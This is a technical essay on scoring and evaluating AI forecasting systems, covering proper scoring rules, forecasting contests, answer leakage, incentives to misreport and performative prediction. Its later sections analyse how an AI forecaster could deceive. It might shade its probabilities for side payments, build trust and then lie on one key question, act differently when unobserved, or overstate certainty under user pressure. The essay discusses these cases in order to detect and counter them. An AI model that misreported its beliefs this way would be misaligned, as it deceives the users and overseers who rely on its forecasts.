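Researchers often compare models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which depends only on the order of the reported probabilities and not on their size. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher report than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Random reports give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

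AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so any change that preserves the order leaves it the same. A model that reports 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't has a perfect AUROC, and so does one that reports 2% and 1%. For independent events, a model maximizes its expected AUROC by reporting its credences, but it does equally well by reporting any other numbers that rank the events in the same order.

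Recalibrating an AI's probability reports can hide how overconfident they were. Raghu and colleagues had an agent built on Gemma 4 31B, an open language model, state its chance of success at each step of 201 customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench. It nearly always said 90%, 95% or 100%, but it completed only 44% of the tasks. They then fitted a curve to each half of the tasks and used it to recalibrate the reports from the other half. This turned reports of 90%, 95% and 100% into about 33%, 34% and 47%.

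The recalibration raised the average log score by 5.67. Before it, the agent scored far worse than a forecaster that always reported the overall success rate, and afterwards it scored very slightly better. AUROC changed only because the two halves had slightly different curves, and the change of −0.010 was well within the margin of error.

The log score changed so much because the agent often reported 100% on tasks it failed. If it had reported 95% every time, its average log loss would have been about 1.7 instead of 6.3. On StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions where the agent did much better, recalibration improved the log score from −0.569 to −0.425, while AUROC rose from 0.701 to 0.709.

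AUROC is still useful to a developer who plans to recalibrate the chosen model, but it is a poor guide for someone who will use the probabilities without recalibrating them, for example to decide when an agent should hand a task to a person.

### Paying for the score instead of the rank

The simplest fix is to pay every forecaster a fixed amount per point of a proper score. Forecasters who want to maximize their average earnings then do best by reporting truthfully. But the organizer has to make many small payments, and a single large prize attracts more attention. Training a model directly on a proper score works the same way, unless the algorithm divides by the spread of scores in each group, which brings back competition between reports.

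Splitting a fixed prize in proportion to scores isn't proper, because the sum of the scores depends on the outcome. Suppose two forecasters share a prize in proportion to one minus their Brier losses, and both think an event is 90% likely. If one reports 90%, the other gets the largest expected share by reporting about 79%. If the event doesn't happen, the honest forecaster scores low, so each point the other earns is worth a larger share of the prize.

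### A lottery that keeps a single prize

Witkowski and colleagues solve this with a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. With n forecasters and one event, it works as follows:

1. Give each report a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus its Brier loss.
2. Start each forecaster with a 1/n chance of winning.
3. Subtract the average score of the other forecasters from the forecaster's own score, divide the difference by n, and add the result to its chance.
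4. Draw the winner using these chances.

The adjustments in step 3 cancel across the forecasters, so the chances always add up to one. A forecaster can affect only its own score, so it maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its expected score. In the opening example, an honest report still has about a 9.1% chance of winning. Reporting 61% now lowers this by about 0.001 percentage points, and reporting 100% lowers it to 7.6%. Attitudes to risk don't matter, because there is only one prize and every forecaster prefers a higher chance of winning it.

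With several events, the organizer averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, even if the events all depend on one election, because the average gives no extra reward for being right on many questions at once.

However, the best forecaster usually loses. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a contest with 173 bots even a perfect one would win at most 1.2% of the time. The contest also can't use the log score, because that score has no lower limit. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest reports picks the better forecaster more often.

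Their second mechanism, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to the forecaster who wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of independent events grows, but it can rise slowly. In the earlier comparison between reports of 70% and 90%, the honest forecaster wins each lottery only 52% of the time, and I-ELF needs more than 3,000 events to be as reliable as a direct comparison of Brier scores is after 99 events. I-ELF also rewards honesty only if forecasters believe that the events are independent. If all the events depend on one election, a forecaster can again gain by betting on the result.

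### Testing over several periods

A lottery does little to help a developer find the best model. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing models over several separate periods, because a model that made one lucky bet is less likely to do well in all of them. Each period needs its own forecasting date as well as its own questions. Otherwise, the outcomes in every period could depend on the same election.

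Suppose the toy model has four periods, each with its own hidden coin and many flips. A gambler beats the honest forecaster overall only if it guesses all four coins correctly, which has a 1 in 16 chance. But if 20 gamblers guess independently, there is a 72% chance that at least one guesses all four correctly. A developer who compares more models therefore needs a test with more periods.

Suitable test periods are hard to find because a model can be tested fairly only on events after its training data ends, and Paleka and colleagues show that the time between that date and a model's release has been shrinking.

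A developer can also combine models instead of choosing one. In the toy model, averaging the two gamblers' reports gives 50%, which is the honest forecast. This works only if the models bet in different directions.

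## Judging from scores whether reports are truthful

Brier's rain table couldn't show whether the forecasters believed what they reported, and neither can scores. If 70% of the events happen, a forecaster who always said 50% and one who always said 90% both have an average Brier loss of 0.25, whether they were sincere or privately believed 70%. An evaluator has to consider other causes of a poor score, starting with missing information, before suspecting misreporting.

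### Missing evidence or a poor report

In the AlphaBet experiment, Ye and colleagues split an agent's avoidable error into an information gap, caused by news the agent didn't find, and a reporting gap, caused by not stating the best forecast its evidence supports.

In the earlier example, the evidence supports a 70% chance that a bill will pass, and learning a key senator's plans would move this to 90% or 50%. If an agent misses an article about those plans and reports 80%, its expected Brier loss is 0.22. A forecaster that had read everything and reported perfectly would still have an expected loss of 0.17. Missing the article adds 0.04, and reporting 80% instead of 70% adds the other 0.01.

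An evaluator sees only the total score, but swapping evidence between models helps separate its parts. Ye and colleagues saved the articles their agent retrieved before and after training, then had four models forecast from each collection without searching for more. The table gives the models' Brier losses on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
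|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model scored better with the articles the agent found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016, so the agent had learned to search better. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from using the evidence better. More than half of that advantage (0.035) remained without any articles.

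The swap compares models with each other. It doesn't measure either gap, because nobody knows the best forecast that a set of articles supports.

Neither gap measures honesty, because the agent's credence doesn't appear in either one. GPT-5.6 Terra made better forecasts than the trained model from the same articles, which suggests that it interprets them better, not that it is more truthful. If the evidence supports 70% but an agent concludes 60%, truthfully reporting 60% produces a reporting gap of 0.01, while falsely reporting 70% produces none. An agent that searches badly can also be truthful about what it found.

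False memories can produce confident errors too. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four leading models to recall how 1,300 past prediction-market questions had turned out and to forecast others. Brier loss was 0.20 higher when a model misremembered all ten of the most similar past questions than when its memories of them were partly correct. It was only 0.07 higher when the model had no memory of any of them. The study is observational, so false memories may not have caused the higher loss. But a model that misremembers the past can report its beliefs truthfully and still be badly overconfident.

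### Comparing the score with simple forecasters

A Brier or log score means little until the evaluator compares it with the scores of simple forecasters on the same questions, such as one that always reports the base rate. In Metaculus' Spring 2026 bot tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no. Always reporting 33% would have given a Brier loss of 0.22, so a model with that score may have learned only that most such questions resolve as no. The evaluator should take the base rate from earlier questions to avoid hindsight. About 70% of questions on Metaculus' main site resolve as no, and always reporting 30% in the tournament would have scored almost the same.

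A prediction market or a crowd of forecasters sets a higher standard. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket, at several dates before each outcome was known. The table shows some of their results, again on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | Most likely option correct |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no search | 0.896 | 32.4% |
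| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no search | 0.650 | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.5, with search and notes | 0.571 | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with search and notes | 0.546 | 57.6% |
| Market price | 0.498 | 64.5% |

Without search, gpt-oss-120b picked the right option more often than chance but had a worse Brier loss than a forecaster that treated every option as equally likely. This suggests its probabilities were much too extreme.

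The evaluator should also count unusable answers separately. When GPT-5.6 Sol kept notes between dates, its Brier loss fell from 0.554 to 0.546, but the notes mainly reduced its unusable answers, which the graders replaced with equal probabilities, from 4.5% to 0.5%. When the model gave a usable answer both with and without notes, the losses were nearly identical.

If a model can see the market price, the evaluator needs to know what score it would get by copying that price. ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, takes half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed ForecastBench's public data on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged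 would have scored 70.9. A forecaster can sincerely adopt the market's probability, but its score then mostly reflects what the traders knew.

The evaluator can split the Brier score into its three parts to check calibration and discrimination. A forecaster with good calibration but little discrimination could be ignorant, or could be hiding what it knows by always reporting the base rate.

### Why different question sets give incomparable scores

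Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions that are like coin flips and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that always reports the base rate has an expected Brier loss of 0.25 on the coin flips and 0.0475 on the rare events. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but reports 50% on every coin flip would have an average loss of 0.125. A second forecaster that knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers its loss on the coin flips to 0.15 would average about 0.099, so the second forecaster would rank higher.

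The problem is worse if forecasters answer different questions. Someone with no skill who says 5% to every rare-event question has a loss of 0.0475, which looks much better than the skilled forecaster's 0.15 on the coin flips. The log score reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. If the forecaster who is skilled at coin flips always reports about 82% or 18% for them, that forecaster's average loss in the mixed test is 0.338, still slightly better than the rare-event expert's 0.347.

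The best solution is to compare forecasters on the same questions. If they answered different questions, the evaluator can report what percentage of the base-rate forecaster's loss each one removed, which is 100% on the rare events and 40% on the coin flips.

ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question because its latest models and its human experts have no questions in common, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's own Brier loss. The published score, on a 0–100 scale, depends on both the adjusted Brier score and the average difficulty of all the questions so far. Dominus found that the human experts' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months of 2026, although their forecasts and adjusted Brier score hadn't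 changed.

### How many questions an evaluator needs

Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening and a forecaster reports 80%. Compared with an honest report of 70%, the exaggeration lowers the Brier loss by 0.05 when the event happens and raises it by 0.15 when it doesn't. On average, it raises the loss by 0.01 per question.

The difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √0.21, or about 0.092. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average (its typical error from chance) is 0.092/√n. The average difference of 0.01 equals two standard errors when

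n = (2 × 0.092/0.01)² ≈ 340.

Even with 340 questions, the measured difference will be less than two standard errors about half the time. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the exaggeration needs about 680 questions.

Checking calibration directly takes fewer forecasts. If the evaluator collects the reports of 80% and 70% of those events happened, the 10-point gap reaches two standard errors after about 84 forecasts. But if only a tenth of a model's reports are near 80%, collecting 84 takes about 840 questions.

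Correlated questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If questions come in groups of ten, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 340 to about 940. Repeated forecasts of one event also provide less information than forecasts of separate events. *Forecast-Dojo* has 797 forecast dates but only 230 events, so it calculates its margins of error by resampling whole events.

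Real comparisons often use too few questions to show whether a small difference in scores is due to chance. In the Spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten expert human forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points on 99 questions. The 95% interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the Pros to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. With the same variation between questions, a 1.25-point lead would need about 840 questions to reach two standard errors.

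### Questions whose answers have leaked

To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers often run backtests, in which a model forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways answers can leak: the evidence may contain later information, or the model may have learned the outcome in training.

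The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model can infer from the date of a 2025 backtest that the answer is no, because the question could not have resolved yes before 2026. The early-resolving questions mentioned before, which make up at least 3.8% of one dataset, reveal their answers in this way, as do at least 10% of the questions in another. In a third dataset, generated from news articles, even weak classifiers could use patterns in the questions to answer over 80% correctly.

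Search engines' date filters are unreliable. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024, they got a page supposedly from January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the group won that October. Even correctly dated results can leak information, because today's search engine ranks old pages using later data. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned prominent results about US politics, an association that dates from the Capitol riot in 2021.

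A modest leak of answers can hide misreporting. If a forecaster reports 80% whenever it believes 70%, its expected Brier loss rises from 0.21 to 0.22. But if it already knows the answers to a tenth of the questions, its average loss falls to about 0.198, which is lower than the 0.21 expected from an honest forecaster without the leak.

*Forecast-Dojo* reduces the risk by using its own dated archive of 18.8 million news articles and choosing events that happened after each model's training data ends. Live tests are even safer. Metaculus gives bots 90 minutes to forecast each question before it closes, and hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots can't copy them.

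### Checks that don't need outcomes

An evaluator can also ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. The probabilities that a bill will pass and that it will fail should add to 100%. An event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December, and two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is alone. The evaluator should ask each question in a separate conversation, since otherwise the model can calculate one answer from another.

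If a model's reports fail a consistency check, we can tell before the outcome is known that other reports would score better. For example, if a model reports 60% for passing and 60% for failing, its two Brier losses add up to 0.52 whatever happens, while reporting 50% for both would give 0.50. Similarly, if it reports 40% for an event by June and 30% for the same event by December, reporting 35% for both would give a lower total loss in every case.

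Inconsistent reports may still be honest, because the model's credences may themselves be inconsistent. A model can also pass the checks with dishonest reports. For example, if its credence that the bill will pass is 70%, it can consistently report 90% for passing and 10% for failing. It can pass much more elaborate checks by answering every question as if some key event were certain, as the gamblers in forecasting contests do. A model that has no information about the bill can pass the checks by reporting 50% for both questions.

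### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros beat the top ten bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

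Results from ForecastBench support the same conclusion. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison depended on the adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems might just be repackaging market prices. It pointed out that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model was shown.

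These are mostly specialized systems that combine language models with search and other tools. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them.

Markets remain hard to beat. All 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo* did worse than the market. However, traders may have had information that wasn't in the archive, and developers have since released stronger models. On ForecastBench, Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median looked better, and with so many entries, about two could look better by chance alone.

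These results are weaker evidence about calibration, because the rankings use overall scores. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus' points are 100 times the difference in log score, so a bot that believes 70% but reports 80% lowers its expected score by about 2.8 points per question. That loss is larger than the bots' deficit in either 2026 tournament, but within the spring tournament's margin of error. The bots could also have been overconfident and made up for it with better information. And a team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' reports, and that median can be well calibrated even if the individual bots are not.

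## Agents that want something besides the score

Scores can't show whether a forecaster is misreporting, so it helps to know when a forecaster would have a reason to misreport. For example, it might want to steer a decision, avoid risk or gain influence.

### A side payment for high reports

Suppose an agent gets the negative of its Brier loss plus b times its report r, because a high report brings it something. For example, a sales assistant might earn more if it tells customers that a product will probably suit them. Its expected total is

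−p(1 − p) − (r − p)² + br,

which is highest at r = p + b/2. If b is 0.2, an agent with a credence of 70% does best by reporting 80%. The exaggeration costs it 0.01 in expected score and earns it an extra 0.02.

A reader who knows b can subtract b/2 from every report. The agent has no reason to respond by exaggerating more, because each extra point on its report is still worth the same. But every agent with a credence of 90% or more reports 100%, and the reader can't tell these agents apart.

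Other smooth, strictly proper scores have the same weakness. In general, the report shifts by b/w(r), where w(r) is the score's weight on the decision threshold at r. This weight is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(r(1 − r)) for the log score. With b = 0.2 and a credence of 70%, the best report under the log score is about 74%.

### Making the score matter more

Multiplying the Brier score by k reduces the shift to b/(2k). With b = 0.2 and k = 10, the agent reports 71% instead of the 80% it would report under the unscaled score.

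The shift also depends on the chance of being scored. Checking only a random tenth of the outcomes is harmless without a side payment, but with one it has the same effect as dividing k by ten. If b = 0.2 and k = 1, the shift grows from 10 percentage points to 100, so the agent always reports 100%. The grader has to multiply the scores by ten to restore the original shift.

Scaling works less well if the agent's benefit depends on a decision. Suppose a company acts when the reported probability reaches 60%, and the agent gains B if it acts. An agent with a lower credence p loses (0.6 − p)² by reporting 60%, so it exaggerates whenever its credence is within √B of the threshold. A benefit of 0.01 can therefore shift a report by up to 10 points. Multiplying the score by k reduces this distance to √(B/k), so reducing it to one point requires k = 100.

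In both cases, the person choosing k needs an upper limit on the outside stake. If b turns out to be 20 instead of 0.2, an agent scored with k = 10 reports 100% whatever it believes. For an agent that could gain control of a company through one false forecast, no affordable score may be large enough. (A larger score also gives the agent more reason to influence the event itself, which is a separate problem.)

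### Subtracting the stake

If the asker knows what the agent stands to gain, it can deduct that amount from the payment. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it. The mayor can pay the forecaster a proper score and subtract the value of the kickback if the hall is rented, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing the decision. Boutilier proves that every proper payment here consists of a proper score minus what the forecaster gains from the decision.

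The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold, as long as the mayor promises to deduct the value of whichever decision follows. Keeping the threshold secret without this deduction reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

If the mayor knows the stake only approximately, the forecaster still has some incentive to misreport. If the deduction is wrong by at most 0.01, the forecaster can gain at most 0.01 by misreporting, and under the Brier score it will misreport by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind and points out that the damage is also limited, because the forecaster is most tempted to lie when its credence is close to the mayor's threshold, where the mayor is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall.

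### Stakes in the outcome

A forecaster may also care about the event itself, but this alone doesn't distort its report. If a system gains 100 points when a bill passes, whatever it reported, those points don't change which report is best. Reports become distorted when the value of a good score depends on the outcome. For example, a business owner who would lose money under the new law needs the forecasting payment more if the bill passes. Overstating the bill's chances then works as insurance, which economists call hedging.

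Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, gives the size of the distortion when the forecaster's reward is a chance of winning a fixed prize. The odds of the best report are the odds of the credence multiplied by

(value of the prize if the event happens) / (value of the prize if it does not).

If the prize is worth twice as much when the bill passes, a forecaster with a credence of 30% again reports 46%. This is the same distortion as when questions resolve twice as often if the answer is yes.

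Tsakas notes that earlier remedies needed ever larger payments, and proposes a test that reveals only the direction of the misreport. It needs some action that makes the event more likely, such as a donation to a candidate's campaign. After the forecaster reports the candidate's chance of winning, the asker offers a choice between two coin tosses:

- Heads brings both the prize and the donation, and tails brings neither.
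- Heads brings only the prize, and tails brings only the donation.

The donation has a 50% chance either way, so the choice doesn't affect the election. A forecaster who picks the first toss wants the prize more when the candidate is likely to win, which means the report was too high. Picking the second toss means the report was too low, and indifference means it was truthful.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

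Proper scores also assume that the forecaster cares only about the average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who is 75% sure that a project will succeed and receives 100 × (1 − (r − x)²), where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 in both cases, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer it to reporting honestly.

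A less risk-averse analyst distorts the report less. If the analyst values money at its square root, so that 100 is worth only twice as much as 25, the best report is about 69%.

When the asker knows how the analyst values money, it can adjust the payment to cancel the distortion. Here it would pay 100 × (1 − (r − x)²)². The analyst values this payment at its square root, which is ten times an ordinary proper score, so it again expects to do best by reporting its true probability.

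The asker often doesn't know the analyst's attitude to risk. Liu and Saona study agents with a standard form of risk aversion, exponential utility, and ask which payments are proper for every degree of it. An extremely risk-averse agent looks only at the lowest payment a report could bring, so all reports short of complete certainty must have the same lowest payment. If two reports pay this minimum in the same outcome, they must also pay the same in the other outcome, or every agent would choose the one that pays more there. That leaves at most two pairs of payments, and by symmetry the boundary between them must be at 50%. The asker can therefore learn at most which side of 50% the credence is on.

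Paying in lottery tickets avoids this limit. Sandroni and Shmaya describe offering a fixed prize and using a proper score to set the chance of winning it. Attitudes to risk then don't matter, as in the lottery for forecasting contests.

Training an AI system on a proper score doesn't by itself make it risk-averse, because the basic training update is based on the average reward. But a trainer can produce the same effect as risk aversion by transforming the score. For example, training on the square root of one minus the Brier loss would push reports on events with a 75% chance toward 69%.

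### How people respond to these payments

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the lottery method on university students. A computer picked a red or a blue urn. The students knew the probability of red, such as 80%, and only had to report it. A report of r gave them a chance of 1 − (1 − r)² of winning $8 if the urn was red, and 1 − r² if it was blue.

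| What students knew about the payments | False reports |
|---|---|
| Full details of the chances of winning | 41.5% |
| Full details and a calculator | 32.5% |
| Only that honesty gave the best chance | 21.7% |

Giving the students full details of the incentives made them less truthful. Their false reports then tended toward 50%, and their attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. The penalty for misreporting was very small. A student who reported 70% instead of 80% lowered the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but raised the chance of winning if the urn was blue from 36% to 51%. This may have appealed to students who wanted protection against the less likely outcome or had trouble combining the two chances. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage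 truthful reports.

Another approach is to correct the reports afterwards. In *A truth serum for non-bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) first observed how each person reported known probabilities, then used that pattern to infer beliefs from later reports. Among their 93 subjects, 15.3% of reports were exactly 50%, when only 5% should have been.

In an earlier and smaller experiment, reported in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) paid 21 people by a version of the Brier score for judging whether a series of coin tosses came from a fair coin. Correcting for each person's choices among gambles changed the average report only from 60.8% to 60.3%. In a second experiment, people who received a flat fee tried as hard and judged as well as those paid by score.

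Some people misreport for reasons unrelated to money. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli found that people overstated their beliefs about themselves by 18% because a higher report gave them more control over the result.

### Giving up score now for influence later

A forecaster with long-term goals can use good scores to gain trust. It might answer honestly for years so that people come to rely on it, then lie on the one question that matters most to it.

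Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and lies once, reporting 20% when its credence is 70%. The lie adds 0.25 to its expected Brier loss on that question and 0.00025 to its average. If its other credences are all 70%, chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.006, so the lie's effect is too small to detect there. The outcome of that one question doesn't reveal the lie either, since events with a 20% chance often happen. The agent gains from lying whenever the money, trust or influence that follows is worth more to it than 0.25 points of score.

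The asker can't easily deduct a benefit that arrives years later in a form nobody predicted. A trainer can at least reward each report separately, so that a worse score on one question never leads to a better reward on another. Training then doesn't teach the agent to make such sacrifices, but it may not remove long-term goals that the agent acquired elsewhere.

### Being trained on a score and wanting it

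The agents discussed so far want a high score, and some also want other things. Training makes a model more likely to give high-scoring reports, but the model need not want a high score or even represent the score.

With a sound algorithm, training pushes a model's reports toward the true frequencies even if the model has no goals, but only on questions like those in training.

Three models could give identical, well-calibrated forecasts during training for different reasons. The first reports its credence to anyone who asks. The second wants a high score and reports its credence because that is the best way to get one. The third has learned a habit of giving numbers that fit questions written in the style of the training set. All three receive the same reward, so the training results can't distinguish between them. If a user then says that nobody will ever check the forecast, the first model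 still reports its credence, the second no longer has a reason to, and the third does whatever its habit produces on an unfamiliar kind of question.

Good behavior learned in training may not carry over to other situations, even if the model has no hidden goal. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with RLCR was much better calibrated on the kind of question it was trained on than on other datasets. A trainer can narrow the gap by including casual requests among the scored questions and by not marking which requests are scored, so that the model can't behave differently on the unscored ones.

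### Do language models shade their reports?

In *Read, Then Shade?*, Hasani Balyani (2026) tested whether a stated payoff changes what a model reports. Four small open models had to tell a client the position of a red circle on a scale from 0 to 20. According to the prompt, the client would move to the reported position, and the model would receive the highest (simulated) payment if the client ended up three units to one side of the circle.

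When the prompt gave the true position as text, three of the models reported exactly the paid position in all 120 cases. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, did so in 19. The same three models still misreported the true position every time when told that the client wanted it. When one model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, had to read the position from a picture, it gave the paid answer in 87 of 120 cases. This rose to 117 when it also had to write down the true position before its report.

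The results depended heavily on wording. Across five versions of the sentence about payment, Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave the paid answer in between 7 and 120 of the 120 text cases. Gemma rarely followed the payment, but it always complied when the prompt offered no payment and described the false position as a goal for the client. The models may therefore have been responding to the prompt as an instruction rather than pursuing a reward, and Hasani Balyani makes no claim about intent.

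*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines how models report the factors behind an answer. Hiding factors had the highest expected payoff under one auditing rule, and reporting them truthfully did under another. When the prompt listed the payoff of each possible report, models switched almost completely between hiding factors and telling the truth, depending on the rule. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule, they were poor at finding the best strategy and told the truth much less often, even where that had the highest expected payoff.

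Social pressure can also act as an outside incentive. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) describe models that overstate their certainty when a user pushes them, even though their internal belief stays the same. The test problems have known correct probabilities, and the same objection counts as evidence or only as pressure depending on how reliable the user is in that problem. An honest model should change its report only when the objection is evidence. Their remedy is to hold the model to the report it would have given without the pressure.

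These experiments used positions, explanations and artificial problems, so they don't directly test whether a model trained on a proper score shades its forecasts of real events. An evaluator could test this without knowing the outcomes by asking such a model the same question in separate conversations, varying whether the model is told about a stake and whether it is told that the forecast will be scored. If repeated answers to a question have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, 200 pairs of answers are enough for a shift of 2 points to reach two standard errors. A difference would be evidence of shading, but finding none would not prove honesty, since the model might shade its reports equally in every condition.

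### Is a pure predictor free of outside goals?

Supporters of oracles can reply that a system trained only to predict has no outside stake. Its training reward contains no term like br, and nothing that happens after the report affects its reward. Developing a hidden goal would use some of the model's capacity without improving its predictions. The audit experiment gives this view limited support, because models that need the payoffs stated explicitly seem unlikely to be scheming over their forecasts.

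The argument is strongest for a narrow system, such as one that turns satellite readings into a chance of rain. It is weaker for language models, even those trained only on next-word prediction, because they learn to reproduce the exaggerations of writers with something to gain, such as people who write sales brochures. A model that does this gives the reader a skewed probability even though it has no stake in the sale.

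Most language models that people ask for forecasts have also had further training, often to please users or complete tasks. If human raters prefer confident answers, training on their ratings adds a reward for high reports, separate from the score. In that case the trainer controls both b and k, and can estimate b by having raters compare answers that differ only in stated confidence.

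## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can change the chance of the event it describes. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's probability that a city will run short of fuel. The higher the figure, the more drivers fill their tanks, and the more likely the shortage becomes. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. A strictly proper score can then reward a false report, even if a good score is the forecaster's only goal.

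### A false report with the best score

Suppose that when the system reports a probability r of a shortage, the chance of a shortage becomes 0.2 + 0.5r. The system's credence equals this chance, so it depends on the report. The report matches the resulting credence only when r = 0.2 + 0.5r, which gives r = 0.4.

The expected Brier loss from reporting r is

(0.2 + 0.5r)(1 − r)² + (0.8 − 0.5r)r² = 0.2 + 0.1r.

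The expected Brier penalty is 0.24 for the truthful report of 40%, but only 0.2 for a report of 0%. The system therefore does best by reporting that a shortage is impossible, even though it believes the chance would then be 20%.

Splitting the loss into its two parts, p(1 − p) and (r − p)², explains the result.

| Report | Chance of a shortage | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from misreporting | Total |
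|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The false report adds 0.04 to the system's expected penalty, but it also makes the outcome easier to predict, which reduces the penalty by 0.08. The log score also rewards a false report. The best report under it is about 18%, which leads to a 29% chance of a shortage.

In this example, the lie happens to make a shortage less likely. If the chance were 0.3 + 0.5r instead, the truthful report would be 60%, but the system would score best by reporting 100%, which would raise the chance to 80%. The score rewards the system for making the outcome more predictable, whether or not that is good for the city.

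### Why the best report is almost never truthful

Oesterheld and colleagues count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the forecaster's credence once the forecaster has made it, such as 40% in the fuel example. Economists proved in 1954 that a truthful public forecast exists whenever the event's chance changes continuously with the report. If the chance jumps, no truthful forecast may exist. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that orders social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. If distancing always prevents the cases and they always occur without it, every forecast is wrong.

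Even when a fixed point exists, it is rarely the report with the best expected score. Write f(r) for the event's chance after a report of r, and G for the convex curve behind the score. The expected score is G(r) + (f(r) − r)G′(r), and its slope is

(f(r) − r)G″(r) + f′(r)G′(r).

The first term pulls the report toward the credence. The second is the gain from moving the event's chance. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the fixed point can be the best report only if the second term is zero too. This happens only if small changes in the report don't affect the event's chance or the curve G is flat at that point. The log and Brier curves are flat only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a randomly chosen smooth f, under mild conditions, the best report has probability zero of being a fixed point unless it is 0% or 100%.

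### How large the error can be

If the best report is between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero, and so

r − f(r) = f′(r) · G′(r)/G″(r).

The error equals the strength of the report's influence times a ratio that depends on the shape of the score. For the Brier score, the ratio is r − 1/2, which is always between −1/2 and 1/2. So if the event's chance never changes by more than L times the change in the report, the error is at most L/2. In the fuel example, L is 0.5, so the limit is 25 percentage points, and the actual error is 20. If a forecast could move the event's chance by at most 2 points in total, at a steady rate, the limit is 1 point.

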